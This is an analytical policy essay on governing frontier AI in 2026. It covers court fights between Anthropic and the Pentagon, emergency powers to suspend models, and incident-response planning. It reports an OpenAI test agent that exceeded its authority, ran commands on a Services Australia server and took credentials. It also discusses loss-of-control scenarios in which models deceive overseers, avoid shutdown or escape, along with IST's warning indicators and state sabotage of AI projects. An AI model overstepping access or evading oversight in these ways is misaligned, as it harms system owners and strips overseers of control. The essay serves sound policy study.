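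When Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic had already been fighting the Pentagon in court for three months, in a dispute where the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its conditions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It could enforce these only as contract terms, since it couldn't see what the military did with the model.

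On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its conditions on the military's use of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the conditions. Rozenshtein thought the legal argument over the second threat was close, though the act's broad wording might favor the government. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it is too valuable to do without.

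Hegseth carried out the first. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases in two courts, and the courts have ruled in opposite ways.

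On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, who suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the military. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

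Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute did not let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The military could still choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 act covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary, which partly explains the different result but not the disagreement about the Constitution.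 The majority held that Hegseth had not overstepped any constitutional limit, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The petition was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

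Neither procurement statute lets the government take a dangerous model away from the public, because both govern only what the government and its suppliers buy. The dispute is still the best evidence of how officials with power over AI companies treat a company they dislike, and of how much of that treatment judges will allow.

### Favoritism and error

The main objection to stopping models this way is that officials who don't have to give reasons can act for bad ones without outsiders being able to tell. In June, the government published no standard that Fable had failed, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. The report that started the affair came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power but also sells its own AI models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw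 Anthropic out.

This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation. Lutnick may have had good evidence and acted in good faith. But an official bent on retaliation would have sent much the same letter, so companies have reason to think that staying on good terms with the White House protects them better than making a safe model.

Officials who decide overnight after hearing only one side will also make more mistakes. If Commerce had let Anthropic respond first, a few days of testing might have shown whether a cheap older model could write the same exploit. A mistaken shutdown also harms security. The organizations using Mythos were looking for flaws in important software, and Axios reports that losing the models set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Developers may also become less willing to share jailbreaks with the government if a single report can take their product offline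 for weeks. Anthropic says probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks could recall any model it chose.

The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House national security lawyer, describes a more general version of the problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). AI systems are one black box, because even their developers can't fully explain what they do, and national security agencies are another, because they work in secret. When agencies use AI, the legislators and judges who should check that the government is acting lawfully and competently face both obstacles. Even the agencies' own lawyers may not understand what they are approving.

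Deeks is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, for instance to choose targets or detain people. The argument extends fairly naturally to the June order, in which officials made a secret judgment about an opaque model. Congress had to ask what the evidence was, and the only court that might have examined it never had the opportunity to.

In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that technology companies can make up for some of the missing public scrutiny, because they see parts of secret programs and can object. Anthropic's experience, which other companies will have noticed, casts doubt on that idea. The company objected to two possible uses of its model, and told the court in California that the government's full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue.

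### The case for speed and secrecy

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's position persuasive because, if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

This is a strong argument when the harm would be irreversible. If the jailbreak really had given the public everything Mythos could do, criminals could have used the model during the months an ordinary rulemaking takes, and publishing the evidence would have taught more of them the technique. A mistaken shutdown is expensive, but the government can reverse it, as it did after 18 days. The appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly in April, when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company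 against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

The argument justifies the June 12 letter much better than it justifies what followed. The government could have kept the technique from the public while sharing the evidence with Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw, and with judges, since American courts regularly examine classified evidence in private. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Lutnick's order had no end date. A similar limit would not have delayed him on June 12, but it would have made him defend the order before the end of the month.

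Congress requires the president to approve each covert action abroad in writing and inform the intelligence committees, which allows scrutiny while keeping the operation secret. Deeks has suggested similar rules for the riskiest national security uses of AI, and they could also work for emergency orders against AI companies.

The law should be clearer for the sake of speed as well as fairness to Anthropic, because relying on a doubtful power is risky in an emergency. Anthropic obeyed within hours, although it thought the order was a mistake. A developer with less to lose from a dispute with the government might have gone to court, argued that using a model isn't an export, and perhaps won an injunction within days. The model would then have been back online, even if it was dangerous.

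In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic itself supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein concludes that Congress will have to write such a process into law if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Rasser adds that the government needs one even if its technical case in June was sound and nobody acted out of spite.

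### Asking a court to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

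The suit avoids most of the faults of the June order. Both sides can present evidence in public, and a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. The suit also targets development, which export law mostly doesn't cover. California's unfair competition law lets a court forbid conduct that a company has only proposed, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a disaster. Quoting the executives is sensible because the companies can't easily dismiss a danger their own leaders have described.

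The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Under that law, a private plaintiff must already have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened is an unusual basis for such a claim. California judges often refuse to use this law to decide complicated questions of economic policy. In this case, a judge would have to define a frontier model, decide what research counts as developing one, and supervise five of the largest technology projects in the world.

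An injunction would bind only the companies that the nonprofits sued, so a Chinese laboratory or a new American one could keep developing models. With appeals, the case could take years, and the defendants would probably release several more generations of models in that time. The suit might do more good by exposing information. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risks that the companies have not published.

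## Whether institutions can notice and respond in time

Legal powers are of little use if officials don't know that an incident has happened. In June 2026 officials acted against Fable within about a day of learning of its jailbreak, but they knew only because Amazon had told them. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website a week later, nobody in the Australian government knew for almost three months.

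### Who does what in an emergency

In an AI emergency, someone in government has to learn that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, decide who leads, act, and then help people recover.

The United States has bodies that could do each of these jobs, though it created most of them for other purposes. The FBI takes reports of computer crime, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports from hospitals, power companies and other important services. Both hear mainly from victims, who may not know that they were attacked or that the attacker was an AI agent. The company running the agent is more likely to know, but no general federal law appears to require it to tell anyone.

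The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would be mostly responsible for judging the danger. The center tests models but has no emergency powers. Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA responsible for assessing models' hacking ability.

The lead agency depends on the kind of emergency. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyberattack while CISA helps the victims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates disaster relief, and the federal health department leads in an epidemic. If an AI agent disabled hospitals in several states, all four could reasonably claim a role, and no standing directive appears to put one of them in charge. White House staff would presumably have to choose during the emergency. The power to act is divided among the Commerce Department, the courts and the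 president. The affected hospitals, companies and state governments would handle most of the recovery, with help from FEMA and CISA.

Britain gives each kind of emergency a lead department, and ministers coordinate the response to serious ones through a crisis committee called COBR. The National Cyber Security Centre handles cyberattacks, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models. Britain also has a more general emergency power than any in LawAI's inventory of American powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, whatever caused it, but those regulations would do little about a model running on servers in Virginia.

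### Readiness on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test American readiness. It describes three plausible scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it lists the ways the federal government could detect the threat and respond, and looks for gaps.

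The loss-of-control scenario begins at a company whose last model made its research two to three times faster. Early estimates put the next model's speedup at tenfold. Tests also show that the new model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety team fears it will soon be able to hack its way out. The company uses the model for its research anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of intelligence explosions but are busy with China and with criminal misuse.

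This is less far-fetched than it was in 2024. METR estimates a rough doubling of speed at Anthropic, which is close to where the scenario starts, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Wasil and colleagues thought the government had critical gaps in detection. They recommended regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They also wanted a dedicated emergency unit, a clearer division of responsibilities between departments, regular drills, and written plans that specify what would activate them. The federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

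A scenario that researchers write themselves can reveal a missing plan but can't show how real officials would behave. Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an invented incident, are better for that. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran two and concluded that there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap" about what loss of control could lead to. This is suggestive at best, because IST ran only two exercises and its own working group had suspected such a gap beforehand.

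*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarizes two 2025 RAND reports on preparing for loss of control of AI. Somani and colleagues propose a framework that stresses organizational readiness and coordination among many parties. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that response planning is urgent and outline how to start, focusing on the institutions and governance it requires. Gruetzemacher also lists a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of gaps in the UK government's arrangements for the same risk. Governments probably hadn't done much planning by 2025, since researchers were still explaining how to start.

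### Warning levels

The exercises appear in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in February 2026. The paper borrows a method from the intelligence agencies, in which analysts who fear an attack decide what signs they would expect before it and then watch for them. IST distinguishes an indicator, a behavior that would suggest a coming loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behavior is occurring.

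It proposes seven indicators. Four concern how an AI system acts toward the people overseeing it: scheming, manipulation, deception, and acting to avoid shutdown or replacement. Another is acquiring resources, such as access to restricted systems, without permission. The last two are competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended and gradually behaving worse as developers update the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed products.

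A scale then turns the evidence into a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, the signs appear only in research settings. At level 2, they appear in isolated incidents with deployed systems, and at level 3, they form consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

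The events of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a research test, which suggests level 1, but they did measurable harm to a real company, which belongs at level 4. The scale seems to rest on the assumption that research systems stay in the laboratory, a flaw that would be easy to fix. A more serious limitation is that raising the warning level speeds up a response only if someone is then required to act, such as by calling a meeting or notifying another agency. A government would have to add those duties itself.

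The method also works best if control is lost gradually, which IST thinks is most likely. But in the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, a system might pass through several levels inside one company before any outsider saw an indication, and a system that was good at scheming would hide the evidence.

### Duties to report and authorize

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, has proposed a law requiring developers to report incidents to the government. Under the proposal, described in Ortega (2025), *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident. For example, if the case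 says that safeguards prevent users from getting help with a pathogen, one user getting that help would be an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate the other departments, and it could investigate, demand access to the model, and require the developer to change its safety procedures. The proposal is modeled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.

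With this definition, legislators wouldn't have to list every kind of incident in advance. But the developer writes the case, so it could limit what it has to report by claiming very little, unless the agency can reject a weak case. The proposal also covers only deployed systems. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been no case for its behavior to weaken. Requiring the case before a developer gives a model internet access would cover such models.

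Gruetzemacher's own framework, from May 2026, covers the response after someone has raised the alarm. It applies only to catastrophic incidents, so the Medicare breach would fall well below its threshold. It divides the incidents that people could still bring under control into two kinds, because they call for different decision-makers. In an accidental loss of control, for instance, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher wants officials to approve automatic interruptions for these cases in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The response would then escalate in steps, each with high-level authorization, because the stronger measures would also hurt the public. Officials would have to make sure the threat was gone before relaxing those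 measures, and the recovery plan would have to keep the government working.

This division of authority makes sense, but officials would need to know which kind of incident they were facing. Anthropic had full records of its own agents and still took about six weeks to correct its first diagnosis of its break-ins. A government would have worse information and less time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that the response should still function when they work poorly. That may be true of automatic interruptions, but it is less plausible for drastic measures that a minister has to approve.

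### Australia's reliance on existing regulators

Australia is a useful test because its government had openly chosen to rely on existing institutions. In April 2026, the government promised in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) to keep building on "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", with established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator deals with AI in aircraft. This leaves decisions to people who know the industry and avoids the cost of a new agency.

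The government took a similar view of its own defenses. In May, it told its agencies to respond to faster, AI-assisted attacks by fixing long-neglected security fundamentals, and said they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

Researchers had warned about this policy's weak point the previous year, in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). They asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five threats using the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment. The threats were unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, easier access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons, and loss of control. The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at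 least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be.

The experts ranked easier access to dangerous capabilities first, giving it a 40 to 50 percent chance. If it happened, they expected between 201 and 1,000 deaths a year, or between $2 billion and $20 billion in annual economic damage. They gave loss of control a 10 to 20 percent chance, and the researchers consider it comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. Depending on the threat, between 78 and 93 percent of the experts rated the government's measures inadequate.

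The probabilities are less alarming than they sound, because "moderate" harm starts at ten deaths or a cost of more than $20 million, and one bad cyberattack could cost that much. AI risk researchers may also worry about it more than typical emergency planners do. The study's most useful finding, which doesn't depend on these forecasts, is that nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, while the medicines and aviation regulators had clear jobs. The researchers thought the national security community should take responsibility for those risks, and they called for an AI safety institute, which Australia has since set up.

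### The Medicare breach

The Strategist published the article on September 10, 2025. Exactly a year later, the Australian government received an email about an AI agent that had exceeded its authority.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays OpenAI's account of an incident in June 2026, when the company was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and the model had trouble finding this. According to Information Age, which went through almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible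 for Medicare. There it ran commands on the server, wrote files, and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered this only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to search its old records. In the same search, it found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and had retrieved configuration data and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

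OpenAI then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It has since said that it wanted to give a full account first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

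The table uses Australian time. Some accounts date the break-in to June 18 because they use a different time zone. Most of the dates come from Information Age. The dates of the report to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and of the first call to OpenAI come from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny.

| Dates in 2026 | What took the time | Length | Existing duty that could have shortened it |
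|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | OpenAI had not noticed or recorded the break-in | 54 days | None on OpenAI. Federal security rules tell agencies to monitor their internet-facing servers, so Services Australia might have caught it |
| August 12 to September 10 | OpenAI investigated before telling Australia | 29 days | None with a deadline. Breach-reporting laws bind whoever holds the data or runs the system, not the intruder |
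| September 10 to 11 | The email sat in a public inbox that staff checked once a day | 35 hours | Agencies should have a process for such reports, but apparently no fixed time for reading them |
| September 11 to 15 | Services Australia confirmed the flaw, with a weekend in between, and told the ASD | 4 days | The duty to report cyber incidents to the ASD, if staff had reported a suspected break-in before confirming it |
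| September 15 to about 19 | Word reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the cyber security coordinator | 4 days | None that clearly applied |
| September 10 to 22 | Services Australia had not yet asked OpenAI for details | 12 days | None, though OpenAI had offered a briefing and the agency only had to reply |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Negligence law may require someone who has created a danger to warn the people exposed to it, but a court would consider that only afterwards. A 24-hour rule like Apollo's, extended to internal models, would have brought the notice forward by four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, which had the server, had noticed the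 break-in.

The government's nine days look short by comparison, but they would be far too long in a faster emergency. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, finished in less than three days.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), examined what went wrong. It found that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. This is understandable, because the email described a software flaw, which the IT department would normally handle.

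PM&C ran the review with several agencies whose conduct was in question, including Services Australia and the ASD, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review's criticism of the government's procedures therefore deserves more weight than its praise for them.

The Australian government changed course quickly. By late September it was discussing AI laws from 2027 that might require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. On November 10 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and it now plans a dedicated regulator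 and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

None of this has created a duty yet. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. Governments often promise a regulator when they are embarrassed, so the change of policy is not strong evidence that the old policy was wrong. The review is better evidence because it found the kind of gap the researchers had described a year earlier, an incident that didn't fit any existing arrangements.

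### Extending the plans for other emergencies

Emergency planners can reasonably reply that they already prepare for causes they can't foresee, because different disasters have similar consequences. A hospital that loses its computers has to divert ambulances and keep records on paper whether the cause is a criminal gang, an AI agent or a flood. On this view, a government should add AI to its existing plans rather than write a separate one. The Medicare breach partly supports this view, since Services Australia's ordinary security staff confirmed the flaw and worked on fixing it without needing to understand why an AI model had exploited it. PM&C also wants the agencies that lead the response to each type of hazard to reassess their plans, which is roughly what the planners recommend.

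The reply is most convincing about recovery, provided that the existing plans work, and Services Australia's may not. *Management of cyber security incidents*, an audit that Australia's national audit office (ANAO) completed before the breach, found that the agency was not well placed to keep operating or to recover after a significant cyber incident. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. In the same report, 82 percent of the federal bodies surveyed rated themselves as having an incident response plan, but the findings on Services Australia suggest that having a plan does not ensure that an agency is ready to use it.

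Methods for noticing an emergency are harder to borrow from other fields. People feel an earthquake, and a new disease sends them to the doctor, but the only evidence of an AI incident may be in a developer's logs. Pandemic planning still offers a precedent. Many countries legally require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, and health officials depend on those reports to know when an outbreak has begun. Legislators had to impose that duty, and a pandemic plan extended to AI would need an equivalent one for the people who see the evidence first. Otherwise, officials would lack the reports they need to know when to activate the plan.

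Existing plans may also work poorly against an opponent that adapts. Planners for war and terrorism are used to such opponents, and cyber responders know to keep a separate communication channel in case the intruder is reading their email. But nobody knows whether those habits would be enough against a very capable AI system.

Drills could answer some of the remaining questions fairly cheaply. Officials could run an AI incident through their existing cyber plan and see where people get stuck. OpenAI's email arrived in the early hours of a Thursday, and nobody read it until Friday afternoon. A test message sent at the same time of the week would have revealed that delay in advance.

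## Whether deterrence and international law can restrain states

After the Medicare breach, Australia could improve its own procedures, but it had no authority over how OpenAI ran tests in the United States. It could only ask the US government to meet whatever duties states owe each other. Those duties would matter even more in a race to build superintelligence, because a project in one country might endanger people everywhere.

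### When private conduct counts as a state's own

International law holds a state responsible for breaking a rule only if the conduct was the state's own. The UN's International Law Commission set out the tests for this in a set of articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law.

Whatever a government body does counts as the state's conduct, even if its officials exceed their orders. So does what private people do on the state's instructions or under its control. A 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice made control hard to prove. The United States had paid, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that the US was not responsible for their abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. A state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it adopts that conduct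 afterwards, as Iran did after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

The Medicare breach does not count as conduct of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that anyone in the US government asked for the test or defended the result. If the National Security Agency had been running the same model, the United States would be responsible even if nobody had authorized the break-in, because state responsibility has no general requirement of intent. International law therefore handles an agent that exceeds its instructions better than American criminal law does, as long as a government is running the agent. If a company ran a test under Executive Order 14409 at the government's request and an agent escaped, US responsibility would depend on how closely officials had directed the work.

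Australia would also have to show that the break-in violated a rule. International law has no general ban on spying, and an agent that copied some files and left the website working did roughly what spies do. France says that any state that penetrates its computer systems may be violating its sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

AI agents also make it harder to establish the facts. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Attack* that one person can run thousands of agents that are indistinguishable from human users, and that agents can generate false clues. Anthropic attributed the 2025 attacks on about 30 targets to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. But "sponsored" is not a legal category, and under the Nicaragua ruling, funding and encouragement would not be enough to make China responsible.

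### The duty to prevent harm

A state that is not responsible for private conduct can still be at fault for failing to prevent it. Lawyers call this duty to prevent harm due diligence. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court relied on the rule that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

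The duty requires reasonable effort and depends on what the government knew. The US government is unlikely to have known about the Medicare breach in June, since OpenAI noticed it only in August. OpenAI has since published a series of similar incidents, so officials can no longer claim not to know that such tests might reach foreign computers. But knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about a specific danger, such as a particular minefield. Governments also disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace, and UN reports in 2015 and 2021 listed it among voluntary norms.

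Environmental law has a more demanding version. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted separate articles on dangerous activities that are otherwise lawful. They apply to any activity that risks significant physical harm in another country, including one with a low probability of disaster. Under these articles, the state where the activity takes place must assess the risk, notify the countries likely to be harmed, and require prior authorization for the activity.

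If applied to frontier AI, those articles would oblige the United States to license its developers, which it has so far declined to do. They fit surprisingly well, because several of the developers' own leaders say that their work carries a low probability of disaster. But many of their procedural duties are not clearly binding. The articles also cover only harm with "physical consequences", so they might apply to the disabling of a hospital but not to the theft of a file. The ICJ confirmed in 2025 that states have a binding and stringent duty to prevent serious harm to the climate, but no international court appears to have extended that reasoning to AI.

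International law would be hard to enforce even after a clear breach. Australia could demand compensation or take countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade commitment. It probably couldn't take the United States to the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute.

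### Whether building a dangerous AI could justify force

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force, but preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Arming rebels, for example, can be a use of force without being an armed attack. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful force. Most governments that have taken a position would also judge a cyber operation by its effects. An operation that killed hospital patients could therefore count as a use of force, and as an armed attack if it killed enough of them.

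Training a model has no such effects. The ICJ also said in the Nicaragua case that the only rules limiting a state's weapons are those the state has accepted. If a government may lawfully build missiles, building a model can hardly be an armed attack.

A government that wanted to strike first would have to argue that it faced an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The test requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, it argued that it had to act before the reactor started up. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

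Some lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. This suits superintelligence better, but nobody knows when that chance will pass, so a government could use the test to justify bombing a data center years early based on a forecast.

If an escaped AI system were already shutting down foreign hospitals, the effects might be as grave as those of an armed attack, although lawyers disagree about whether harm that no person intended can count as one. The United States and some other countries also claim a right to strike armed groups abroad when the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. They could extend that argument to servers running an escaped system. Existing law thus gives states somewhat more room to use force after control of a system has been lost than before, but by then force may no longer help.

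### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states might restrain each other out of fear. It calls this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

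The theory starts with a government that sees a rival racing toward superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes are bad for the government, so it will disable the project before it succeeds. Every state knows the others would do this, so none will make an all-out attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position and need only recognize it.

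For deterrence to work, states have to be able to monitor each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The projects also have to stay vulnerable to attack. Data centers above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the staff could still be bribed or threatened.

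A government would begin with spying. It could then secretly sabotage an AI project, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply with malware, then bomb data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on this ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They would put data centers far from cities and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary chatbots. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only a verdict, which would protect commercial secrets. States could also agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to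 buy time for better verification, not to last for decades.

Secrecy makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. But engineers who blame bad luck will try again. To deter its rival, a government has to let it know that the failure was deliberate, and then the government loses much of the benefit of acting secretly.

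### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | An all-out attempt at AI dominance |
| How rivals find out | Satellites and radar detect a launch within minutes | Spies or inspectors piece it together from chips, staff and research |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centers, power supplies, chips and model weights |
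| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays the project, perhaps by months |
| Cost of a false alarm | Nuclear war | Anything from a spoiled training run to a war between nuclear powers |

The most important difference between nuclear retaliation and sabotaging an AI project is timing. A state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but it has to decide on sabotage by guessing what the project will become. A threat to spoil a training run is more credible than a threat to destroy a country, but a government may decide that advanced AI is worth several spoiled runs. The Stuxnet malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly made, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

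The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They regard attacks on AI projects as closer to preventive war than to mutual assured destruction, and doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, focused on detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites cannot photograph a better algorithm, so spies might miss a breakthrough or raise a false alarm.

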